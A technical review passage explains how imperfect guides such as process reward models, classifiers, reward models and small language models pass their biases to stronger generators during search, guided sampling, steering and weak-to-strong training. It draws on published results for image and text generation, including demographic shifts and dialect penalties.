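Dalal and colleagues tested this with three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions in ten subjects. With a 7-billion-parameter process reward model as the guide, widening the beam from one path to four raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points. They also tried guiding the search by each generator's perplexity on its own text, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model. Widening the beam then left one generator's accuracy flat and lowered the other two by 4 and 5 points, though results varied considerably between runs.

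The formula assumes the pool contains only one good candidate, however large the pool is. If good candidates make up a constant share of the pool, such noise can't make the guide's choice worse than a random pick, just as in best-of-N. A guided search that does clearly worse than a single unguided attempt is therefore evidence of systematic error.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) report such a result in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. Their guide, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, was larger than their main generator, a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion. They trained a second guide from the same 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether an unfinished answer would end up correct. The table shows accuracy on four of their five benchmarks.

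| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided attempt | 71% | 56% | 35% | 44% |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77% | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| Beam search on predicted success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 55% |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency | 81% | 70% | 55% | 65% |

Searching for correct steps helped on MATH, which resembles the process reward model's training data, but hurt results on the other three benchmarks. Fadeeva and colleagues point to a likely blind spot. The model can give a high score to a step that only restates the problem, because the step is correct even though it makes no progress. Consistent with this explanation, the search on step correctness generated about 60% more text than the search on predicted success, although both kept five paths with five candidates each. This evidence is indirect, and counting restatements in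 the final answers would have measured the inherited bias directly.

Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, the method in the last row, uses both guides but selects steps more randomly. The generator proposes a step, and the system accepts it with a probability that rises with the two scores. After five rejections, the system draws one of the rejected steps, favouring those with high scores. It builds five answers independently this way and takes a majority vote, so a bad decision in one answer does not affect the others.

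Fadeeva and colleagues also added increasing amounts of random noise to the guides' scores, using 100 questions each from MATH, ScienceQA and a set of olympiad problems. Accuracy generally fell as the noise grew. Their method was comparatively stable, particularly on ScienceQA, where beam search lost more accuracy. But the noise was unrelated to each step's content, so the test covers only random error. To test for inherited bias, one could raise the score of every step that has a chosen feature, such as a restatement, and count how often that feature appears in the answers.

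### How small preferences add up, and how backtracking removes them

A system can also draw each next piece of text at random, with a probability proportional to the generator's probability times the guide's score, instead of keeping the top few candidates. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy example to show how a slight bias grows under this method. The generator writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. A string is good if it contains only *a* and *b*, in any mix. The guide recognises every *c*, but it slightly overrates any unfinished string that ends in *a*.

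If the guide overrates such strings by 10%, each letter is an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In strings of 101 letters, a is then more common than b about 68% of the time, and in strings of 1,001 letters about 93% of the time. No string contains a c, so every string would pass an accuracy test. If the guide scored only finished strings, the same error would affect only the last letter. In general, an error of relative size ε changes the output substantially once the length reaches roughly 1/ε², which is 100 letters for a 10% error.

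Their remedy lets the system either add a letter or remove the last one at each step. The probability of adding a letter is proportional to the generator's probability for it times the guide's score for the longer string. The probability of erasing is proportional to the guide's score for the current string. If the guide overrates a string, the system is more likely to move to it but also more likely to erase its last letter, and in the long run these two effects cancel.

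Backtracking also helps when the guide detects mistakes late. Suppose the guide's score ignores the newest symbol. Candidates that differ only in that symbol all score the same, so a system that only moves forward gets no guidance. One step later, the score reflects a mistake in that symbol, and a system that can erase is then more likely to undo it.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the output can come as close as desired to the ideal distribution if the system has an exact score for finished answers and the guide's estimate for every unfinished answer is within a fixed factor of the true value. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, or with the square in a modified version.

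These assumptions exclude some of the errors that matter most in practice. A guide that gives a positive score to an opening with no route to a good answer is off by an infinite factor, and the system could spend a long time on that opening. If the guide also scores the finished answers, backtracking cannot remove its bias in those scores. A second theorem does not require the final score to be exact, and it requires the guide's errors to be moderate only on average over good answers. In return, it guarantees only that most good answers keep at least some fraction of their proper probability.

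One backtracking experiment measured skew among valid outputs, which is rare in this literature. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, guided by a small network that read the generator's internal states. A final exact check ensured that only valid outputs were counted. The experiment compared the lengths of the test cases with the lengths that ideal sampling would produce. Backtracking reduced the error from 92 to 70 on the paper's measure, a drop of about a quarter. The mix of data types and the number of distinct test cases hardly changed.

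### Small language models guiding large ones

Weak-to-strong search, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, introduced, was an early attempt to steer a large language model with much smaller ones. The guide consists of two versions of a small model, one from before and one from after training on preferences. The score of a piece of text is

log(probability under the trained version) − log(probability under the untrained version)

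so text scores well if the preference training made it more likely. A weakness that affects both versions equally cancels out. Anything the training added remains, including a taste for long answers if the training taught one. The large model writes several continuations of, for example, 30 tokens (words or parts of words), the system keeps those with the best scores, and the process repeats.

A weak guide can improve a much stronger generator. The method improved summaries by models of up to 8 billion parameters when the guide was GPT-2, which has 124 million. In a harder test, Zephyr, a guide with 7 billion parameters, steered Llama 3 with 70 billion. GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers with its own, and a statistical adjustment removed the advantage of longer answers. Llama's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, although Zephyr's own win rate was only 13.2%.

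These results measure average quality, and most later studies of search in language models also report accuracy or coverage. But Zhou and colleagues also give win rates without the length adjustment, and comparing the two rates gives a hint about bias. When another 7-billion-parameter guide, Tulu 2, steered Llama, the unadjusted win rate rose by 7.6 points and the adjusted one by 4.7, as one would expect if the answers had become longer. Preference training had raised Tulu's own unadjusted win rate by 2.7 points but its adjusted one by only 0.4, so much of what it learned may have been to write more. The pattern didn't hold when the same guide steered GPT-3.5, whose adjusted win rate rose more than its unadjusted one.

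### Tracking one guide's score against the others

Work on image generation comes closer to measuring inherited bias. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a generator with 3.4 billion parameters that produces an image as a sequence of 256 tokens. The first few tokens define a rough version of the whole image, so a guide can score it early. The guide was CLIP, a model with about 150 million parameters that measures how well an image matches a caption.

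Gao and colleagues used CLIP's score to guide the search, but also recorded scores from two other models. ImageReward was trained on 137,000 human comparisons of images, and the aesthetic scorer rates how attractive an image is, regardless of the caption. The table shows average scores over 300 captions as CLIP was used to steer at more points in the sequence.

| Selections by CLIP | CLIP score | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
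|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.9 | 0.35 | 4.51 |
| 8 | 87.7 | 0.49 | 4.52 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 0.56 | 4.52 |
| 64 | 98.3 | 0.60 | 4.49 |
| 128 | 104.2 | 0.58 | 4.45 |
| 256 | 111.5 | 0.43 | 4.41 |

CLIP and ImageReward scores both rose up to 64 selections, so the images were probably improving. Between 64 and 256 selections, the CLIP score rose another 13 points while the ImageReward score fell below its level at 8 selections. Those later gains seem to come largely from errors specific to CLIP. The effect was stronger with Janus, a 1.3-billion-parameter generator. Going from 9 selections to 576 raised its CLIP score from 87.6 to 92.2 and lowered its ImageReward score from 0.15 to −0.19.

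A second scorer can expose only errors it doesn't share with the guide, and a gap between their scores doesn't show which feature the search exaggerated.

Gao and colleagues provide more specific evidence with GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number and arrangement. They ran the same search with different guides, including GenEval's own checker. The table shows how often the images failed on prompts that specified the number of objects or their relative positions.

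| Guide | Failures on counting | Failures on position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 84% |
| Aesthetic scorer | 50% | 87% |
| CLIP | 37% | 80% |
| ImageReward | 29% | 73% |
| Combination of eight guides | 26% | 83% |
| GenEval's checker | 19% | 59% |

If GenEval's checker stands in for a repaired guide, the error inherited from the aesthetic scorer on counting is 31 points. The scorer added 9 points by favouring images with the wrong number of objects and left in the other 22 by failing to reject them. The error inherited from CLIP is 18 points on counting and 21 on position, even though its images were better than unguided ones on both. These estimates are probably too high, because the checker differs from each guide in more than one error. It also both steers and grades the images in the last row, so its mistakes count as successes.

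Adding up the rankings of eight guides worked well for counting but was barely better than using no guide for position. ImageReward alone did much better on position, as did a guide that locates the objects in the image. The other six guides gave little or no help with position, and their rankings probably outweighed those of the two that did.

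## What happens when a classifier or small model bends the generator's probabilities directly?

A guide that ranks drafts or prunes a search can only choose among things the generator has written. A guide can also act earlier, by changing the probabilities from which the generator draws each word or by adjusting the pixels of an unfinished image. This requires only one draft, and strong adjustments can produce things the generator would almost never make on its own.

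### How classifier guidance works

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image is left. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used a classifier to steer large diffusion models, building on earlier work with smaller ones. The classifier estimates p(c|x), the probability that image x belongs to class c, such as "hen".

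Bayes' rule gives the distribution of images that belong to the class:

p(x|c) = p(x)·p(c|x) / p(c)

Here p(x) is the generator's own probability for the image. The denominator is the same for every image, so the target is proportional to p(x)·p(c|x). To steer harder, one raises the classifier's part to a power w, the guidance scale:

target ∝ p(x)·p(c|x)^w

A diffusion model doesn't compute p(x) itself. It estimates the gradient of log p(x), which is the direction in which small changes to the pixels would make the image more probable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the steered direction is

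∇ log p(x) + w·∇ log p(c|x)

At each step, the generator predicts a mean and variance for the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler shifts that mean by w times the variance times the classifier's gradient.

Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier used the first half of the generator's network design. With w = 1 and a generator that had not learned the class labels, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the requested class, but they didn't look like that class. With w = 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images looked right. Their FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images, fell from 33 to 12 (lower is better).

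The images also became less varied. In a generator that had learned the class labels, recall (the share of real images that resemble something the generator produces) fell from 0.63 without guidance to 0.52 at w = 1 and 0.32 at w = 10. An unusual picture of a hen gets a lower hen probability than a typical one, so strong guidance removes it even if it is a good picture.

### How a classifier's bias grows with the guidance scale

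Suppose a user asks for a hen, and 5% of the images would show a fence if the classifier were accurate. The actual classifier gives any picture with a fence k times the hen probability it should. This multiplies the odds of a fence in the target distribution (images with one divided by images without) by k^w, because every image with a fence gains that factor and the others don't.

If k = 2 and w = 1, the odds go from 5:95 to 10:95, and 9.5% of the images show a fence. If w = 5, the odds go to 160:95, and 63% of the images show one.

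| How much the classifier overrates fences | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10% (k = 1.1) | 5.5% | 8% | 12% |
| By half (k = 1.5) | 7% | 29% | 75% |
| By a factor of two (k = 2) | 9.5% | 63% | 98% |

The same rule applies to blind spots. Suppose 30% of the generator's hens have three legs, and an accurate classifier would score those pictures half as high as normal ones. At w = 5, it would divide the odds of a third leg by 32, leaving it in 1.3% of images. A classifier that ignores legs scores these pictures twice as high as it should, so k is again 2, and 30% of the hens still have three legs. The inherited bias is 29 points at w = 5 but only 12 at w = 1, because the share of three-legged hens stays at 30% while an accurate classifier would remove more of them at the higher scale.

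A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far it can overrate anything. If the correct hen probability for a picture is 0.95, k is at most 1.05, and even at w = 5 the odds grow by less than a third. The bias has most of its effect on pictures the classifier is unsure about.

A reward model's scores usually have no such ceiling. Developers who steer with one often maximise the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the unsteered generator, where a smaller β means stronger steering. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, include a proof that the best distribution under this objective is

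target ∝ p(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

If the reward model gives every answer with some feature an undeserved bonus b, the odds of that feature grow by a factor of exp(b/β). With a bonus of 0.5, a feature found in 5% of answers rises to 28% when β = 0.25 and to 89% when β = 0.1. Classifier guidance is the special case in which the reward is log p(c|x) and β is 1/w.

### Where real samplers depart from the target

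These rules describe the target distribution, which real samplers only approximate. In their derivation, Dhariwal and Nichol treat the classifier's gradient as constant within each step, which is reasonable when the steps are small.

Raising the classifier's score to a power while the image is still noisy causes a less obvious problem. Suppose one noisy image is equally likely to become either of two finished pictures, with hen probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its score is the average, 0.5. A second noisy image is certain to become a picture with a hen probability of 0.5, so its score is also 0.5. At w = 5, the sampler gives both the same weight, 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. But the target applies the power to the finished pictures' probabilities before averaging. The average of 0.9⁵ and 0.1⁵ is about 0.3, so the sampler should favour the first noisy image more than nine times as strongly.

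*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in practice, guidance pushes the image towards a higher score at each noise level without following the intended distribution. This can make colours too saturated and cause whole types of image to disappear. The factor k^w is therefore a rough estimate of an inherited bias, which could be larger or smaller.

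Text has a similar difficulty. Cohen and colleagues show that the ideal adjustment to a word depends on the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the generator might continue after it, so it changes with everything written so far. Their method instead gives each token a fixed adjustment, the same at every position. This still improved Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and reasoning questions, but a fixed penalty on a word would be the same whether the word was used as an insult or mentioned neutrally.

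### When the gradient leads into a blind spot

Ordinary training teaches a classifier which label to give an image, but doesn't check how its score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Guidance uses these changes, the classifier's gradients, to steer the generator. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof that one can alter a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss. Two classifiers with the same test results could therefore steer a generator in quite different directions.

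In an adversarial attack, researchers use such gradients to fool a classifier. They change an image's pixels in the direction that raises the score for a wrong label, and a change too small for people to notice can be enough. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that classifier guidance resembles such an attack. Both follow the gradient towards a higher score, whether or not the image looks more like the class.

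The generator provides some protection, because its gradient keeps pulling the image back towards plausible pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. But at w = 1, their classifier gave the requested class a probability of about 50% even for images that didn't look like that class.

Kawar and colleagues tried to repair the gradients by training a classifier of the same design on noisy images that an attack had altered to fool it, each paired with its correct label. The attack made at most seven small changes to each image and stopped as soon as it fooled the classifier. The original and new classifiers then each steered Dhariwal and Nichol's generator, at the guidance scale that worked best for that classifier.

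| Guide | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

People compared 200 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same noise, with one image guided by a robust classifier and the other by an ordinary one. The robust classifier's image got more votes in 61.5% of pairs, and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. The individual votes were closer, with 40% for the robust classifier's images, 32% for the ordinary classifier's, and the rest undecided.

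This comparison nearly fits the definition of inherited bias, because the generator, the noise and the classifier's design stayed the same while one kind of error shrank. Robust training helped only moderately and slightly reduced variety further. It also targets only errors that small changes to the pixels can trigger, so a classifier that relies on nearby fences to recognize hens could still pass every test for those errors.

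### Reward models that change the people in pictures

Recent work on images uses reward models more often than classifiers and has found large shifts in who appears in the pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three generators that turn random noise into an image in a single step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD. They kept the generators fixed and used the reward model's gradient to repeatedly adjust the starting noise to raise the image's score. This method maximizes the score rather than sampling from a target distribution, so the odds rule doesn't apply, and even a slight preference in the reward model could change nearly every image if the adjustments go on long enough.

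One set of prompts named the person's race and gender, such as "a photo of a Black woman holding a cellphone", and included nothing sexual, unsafe or revealing. With PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, the share of pictures that an automatic classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

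Abdel Magid and colleagues also used prompts that left race and gender open, such as a request for a doctor at a hospital. They started with images of people from particular groups and optimised them. After optimisation with either ImageReward or HPS, another model of human preference, an automatic classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as White. After optimisation with ImageReward, it labelled more than 39% of the images of women as men.

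These figures compare steered images with unsteered ones, so they measure what the guide added but not what it failed to remove. The automatic classifiers also make mistakes. But the direction of the change matches the reward models' scores. When Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differed mainly in race or gender, HPS and ImageReward generally ranked the images of White people highest. The reward models therefore probably caused much of the shift.

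Some of these preferences come from the people who supplied the training data. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces and told them all the images were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

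Mannering and colleagues then took 100 photographs of faces and used software to vary 40 attributes one at a time, producing 16,000 images. In four of the five preference models they tested, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute did, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.68. Two scorers that had not learned from human preferences showed no such pattern. Aligning image generation with the preference models made faces younger and more feminine, and could override a prompt that explicitly asked for an unattractive face. Ignoring that request is plainly an error, though it is debatable whether beauty is part of quality when the user hasn't specified.

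ImageReward was the exception among the five, with a coefficient of only 0.30. Its annotators' instructions stressed fidelity over taste, which may explain the difference. Yet ImageReward was one of the two guides that most often turned Black people into White people, so a guide that does well on one bias can do badly on another. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnicity biases from preference data through image reward models to video generators.

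### Small models that steer large ones word by word

In text generation, the same use of Bayes' rule multiplies the generator's probability for each possible next word by the probability that the text will have the desired property if that word comes next. The guide must therefore score many candidate words at every position.

Several methods do this in practice. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired property. PPLM adjusts the generator's internal states along the gradient of a small classifier that takes them as input. GeDi uses a small language model that can write in either of two styles, such as toxic and non-toxic. It compares each candidate word's probability under the two styles and uses Bayes' rule to turn the ratio into the probability that the text is non-toxic.

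DExperts and proxy-tuning drop the classifier and use two small language models. In DExperts, one small model has learned from desirable text and the other from undesirable text. In proxy-tuning, they are the tuned and untuned versions of the same small model. Either way, the large model's probability for each word changes by a ratio:

steered probability ∝ p(large) × [p(small, desirable or tuned) / p(small, undesirable or untuned)]^α

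where α sets the strength. Zhou and colleagues' weak-to-strong search scores longer pieces of text with the same kind of ratio, and here too, errors that the two small models share cancel out.

Suppose both versions of a small model give Sydney an 80% probability of being the capital of Australia. The ratio for Sydney is 1, so the large model keeps its own, correct answer. Now suppose tuning multiplied the small model's odds of ending a sentence with an exclamation mark by eight. If the large model would have used an exclamation mark 5% of the time, it now does so about 30% of the time (with α = 1).

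The small model's gaps in knowledge can still pass to the strong model if tuning changes how the small model expresses them. For example, learning to answer confidently may raise the small model's probability for Sydney, the wrong city, from 40% to 80%, and the ratio of the tuned to the untuned probability then favours Sydney.

A small model can also supply a direction in its internal states that is used to steer a larger model. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) took directions that steer Gemma-2B, including one that makes it talk about dogs, and learned a mapping that carries them into Gemma-9B. The larger model then talked about dogs too. The tests measured whether the intended effect transferred, but side effects of the direction in the small model could also transfer.

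### What toxicity classifiers did to dialect and minority topics

The most direct measurements of inherited bias in this kind of text steering come from 2021 research on stopping language models from producing insults and slurs. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) used GeDi and PPLM to steer GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters. GeDi's guide was GPT-2 small, about a third of that size, and PPLM's was a classifier on the generator's internal states. Both guides learned from online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not.

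Some of those labels were wrong because annotators who didn't know African-American English often mistook it for toxic language. Many of the toxic comments were also attacks on minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appeared in them unusually often. A guide trained on these labels could learn to treat the dialect or the words as signs of toxicity.

Xu and colleagues compared non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English with equivalents in African-American English, and with non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. PPLM made the tweets harder for the generator to predict, multiplying perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities.

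They also varied the strength of GeDi. Without steering, perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. Under the strongest steering they plotted, it was almost 400 times as high. The factor k^w predicts that the gap will grow with strength, but some of the growth may have come from random error. GPT-2 small probably models the dialect poorly, and amplifying noisy scores raises perplexity even if the scores have no consistent bias.

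Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared short continuations from the steered and unsteered models for 50 prompts in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower for prompts in African-American English. Crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuation more on-topic half as often for those prompts as for the White-aligned ones.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of making a larger generator, with 1.4 billion parameters, less toxic. The filter in the table below sampled up to four continuations and returned the first that a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, classified as safe. In the row on filtered data, the generator was trained only on documents that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored as very low in toxicity. Each percentage is the chance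 that Perspective API rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic.

| Method | After a toxic prompt | After a non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Training on filtered data | 41% | 17% |
| Filter on the output | 31% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most continuations with high toxicity scores to be harmless. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 after training on filtered data, 30% contained the word "gay".

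The generator trained on filtered data also became worse at modelling text about some groups. Before filtering, its loss (the average negative log-probability per token) was almost the same on sentences about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it was higher on the sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase afterwards. These biases came from the choice of training data, so they show what toxicity classifiers penalise, but not how the same classifiers would affect text if they guided the generator as it wrote.

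For the filter on the output, the increase in loss was small and similar across groups, from 0.09 to 0.13. Welbl and colleagues warn that this doesn't rule out bias. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 texts about female actors and nothing else. It multiplies the probability of such a text by no less than 1/100, which raises the loss by at most log(100) divided by the number of tokens. For a text of 100 tokens, that is at most about 0.05 per token, even though the filter has removed almost all texts about female actors. A large gap in loss is still good evidence of bias.

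The generators in both papers are tiny by current standards, so the papers' figures are poor predictors of how a system built today would behave. But the odds rule applies to generators of any size. If a classifier halves the score of every text that mentions a minority, the ideal target at w = 5 divides the odds of such a mention by 32.

### Subtracting a weak model's errors

A weak model can also serve as an example of what to avoid. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, start from the observation that small language models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do. Their method scores each possible next token by

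log p(large) − log p(small)

and searches for the text with the highest total. A repetitive phrase scores poorly because the small model finds it even more likely than the large one does. In one of their examples, the large model gives the correct year, 1961, a probability of only 10%, but the small model gives it much less, so the year wins.

Subtraction alone fails badly. A nonsensical token to which the large model gives a probability of three in a billion can score highly if the small model gives it a probability thousands of times lower. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 1, so the right continuation scores close to zero. Li and colleagues therefore consider only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token. Without this rule, MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

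The experiments subtracted a small model's predictions from a large model's, pairing OPT models of 13 billion and 125 million parameters, and GPT-2 models of 1.5 billion and about 100 million. On average, human raters judged the result more coherent than ordinary sampling from the large model 2.6 times as often as they judged it less coherent. Within the GPT-2 family, a larger gap in size gave better text. A far cruder guide, which predicts each word from only the previous two, lowered the score on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text, to 0.73 because its mistakes didn't resemble the large model's. The method also did badly on summarisation, where the small model was already good and subtracting its predictions removed much that was right.

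Karras and colleagues applied the same idea to images and called it autoguidance. The guide is a smaller, less trained version of the generator, and each step extrapolates away from its prediction:

steered prediction = strong + (w − 1)·(strong − weak)

With w = 1, the guide has no effect. Suppose the correct brightness of a pixel is 10, the strong model predicts 11 and the weak one predicts 13. With w = 1.5, the steered prediction is 11 + 0.5 × (11 − 13) = 10, which is correct. If the weak model had instead predicted 8, the result would be 12.5, which is further off than the strong model alone. The method works if the weak model errs in the same direction as the strong one, but by more. An error that only the weak model makes appears in the output with its sign reversed, so the picture comes out too bright if the guide makes pixels too dark.

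In general, if the weak model's error is m times the strong model's, the errors cancel at a guidance scale of w = 1 + 1/(m − 1). An experiment by Karras and colleagues fits this well. They damaged a good image generator slightly to make the strong model, and twice as much to make the weak one. Dropout (switching off random parts of the network) at 5% raised the strong model's FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and guidance from a weak model with 10% dropout brought it back to 2.55. With extra input noise at 10% in the strong model and 20% in the weak one, guidance lowered FID from 3.96 to 2.56. If doubling the damage doubles the error, the formula gives w = 2 as the best scale, and the measured values were 2.25 for dropout and 2.00 for noise. No amount of guidance helped when the strong model had one kind of damage and the weak model had the other.

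Autoguidance also improved undamaged generators. A smaller version of the image model EDM2-S, with a sixteenth of the training, lowered the full model's FID from 2.56 to 1.34 when used to steer it. Classifier-free guidance, the usual alternative, subtracts a prediction made without the class label. It reached only 2.23 and tended to reduce each class to a few standard compositions. Autoguidance largely avoided this because both of its models are trained to produce the same range of images.

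Proxy-tuning, contrastive decoding and autoguidance all use a difference between two models. In proxy-tuning, the two small models should make the same errors, so that their difference contains only the effect of tuning. In contrastive decoding and autoguidance, the weak model should make the same errors as the strong one, but more severely.

A suitable weak guide can be hard to find. In Karras and colleagues' experiments, neither training the guide on less data nor reducing its numerical precision seemed to help. Making a guide by artificially damaging a generator also failed. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) nevertheless proposes damaging the generator with dropout, on the hypothesis that the damaged copy will make the same errors as the generator, but larger. An early snapshot of a smaller model would be the natural guide for a large image generator, but Karras and colleagues note that such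 snapshots are not usually available.

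## When does a strong student copy a weak teacher's mistakes?

A guide can label examples for the generator to learn from, instead of adjusting the generator's probabilities. In this training, the guide is the teacher and the generator is the student.

A strong student doesn't have to copy its teacher's mistakes. Suppose a small model labels thousands of product reviews as positive or negative but takes sarcasm literally. A large model trained on those labels could fit them perfectly by taking sarcasm literally too. It could also learn to sort the reviews correctly, which its earlier training has probably prepared it to do, and not match the labels on the sarcastic ones.

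### How much of the gap a student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on the small model's labels, and a second copy of the large model on correct labels. The second copy shows what the student could do with a perfect teacher, so its accuracy serves as a ceiling. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

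share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In one test, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that correctly labeled 56.6% of a set of photographs. The student was a classifier built on DINO ViT-B/8, a newer model that had learned from images without labels. The student scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points, or about 42%, of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the student trained on correct labels.

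The student loses the other 10.7 points by learning from AlexNet instead of from correct labels. Correct labels serve as the repaired guide in the definition of inherited bias, but they fix every error at once, so the experiment measures the total inherited error and not any particular bias.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, all converted to yes-or-no questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of it, but students close in size to their teachers sometimes recovered more than 40%.

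Results were worst when the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is what a reward model does. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. A developer who trains a large reward model on a small one's judgements should therefore expect only a slight improvement over the small one. Burns and colleagues raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without any preference labels.

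### Agreement on the teacher's mistakes

Burns and colleagues also counted how often student and teacher gave the same answer. On yes-or-no questions, a student that was always right would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right. Agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so the students shared some of their teachers' mistakes. Some of these shared mistakes would occur without copying, because some questions are hard for both models.

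Larger students agreed with their teachers less, especially on the questions the teachers got wrong. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. Some of the trend may have a simpler explanation, which is that larger models are more accurate to begin with, so they would share fewer mistakes with a weak teacher even if they were just as prone to copying.

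Copying increased as training went on. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 points on chatbot preferences. But finding that peak requires correct labels, which a developer with only a weak teacher doesn't have. With unlimited data, a flexible enough student that simply fitted the teacher's labels would reproduce all of the teacher's errors and recover nothing.

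The copied errors may affect a student's answers more than its internal representations. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a student on weak labels, then used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to its internal states. The classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one fit to the original model's states and 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the student's internal states, so a developer with some correct labels might be able to correct some of the copied errors.

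### Letting the student disagree

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective, the confidence loss, that rewards the student for trusting its own verdicts. It has the same effect as replacing each of the teacher's labels with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's verdict

The student's verdict is 1 if its own probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives a sarcastic review a 30% probability of being negative, while the student's probability is above the threshold. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training strengthens the student's disagreement. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student learns mainly from the teacher at first.

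With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the teacher less often, mostly on questions the teacher had got wrong. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. This makes sense because the loss strengthens the student's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so it should help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher.

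The method also needs a sensible threshold. Burns and colleagues set it so that half the examples in each batch fell above it and half below. This works for yes-or-no questions with balanced answers but would be hard to adapt to open-ended writing.

### Errors with a pattern are easier to copy

How much a student copies also depends on the kind of errors in its labels. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues took a mid-sized model's internal representation of a set of science questions. The teacher was a linear classifier that could use only some of the features in that representation, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore imitate the teacher exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. When Burns and colleagues instead introduced the same number of errors by flipping correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its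 labels.

They also placed all the errors on the longest questions, again keeping the total the same. Students learned these errors much faster than those of a real weak model. Length is easy for a language model to detect, so a teacher's length bias may be among the first mistakes a student learns.

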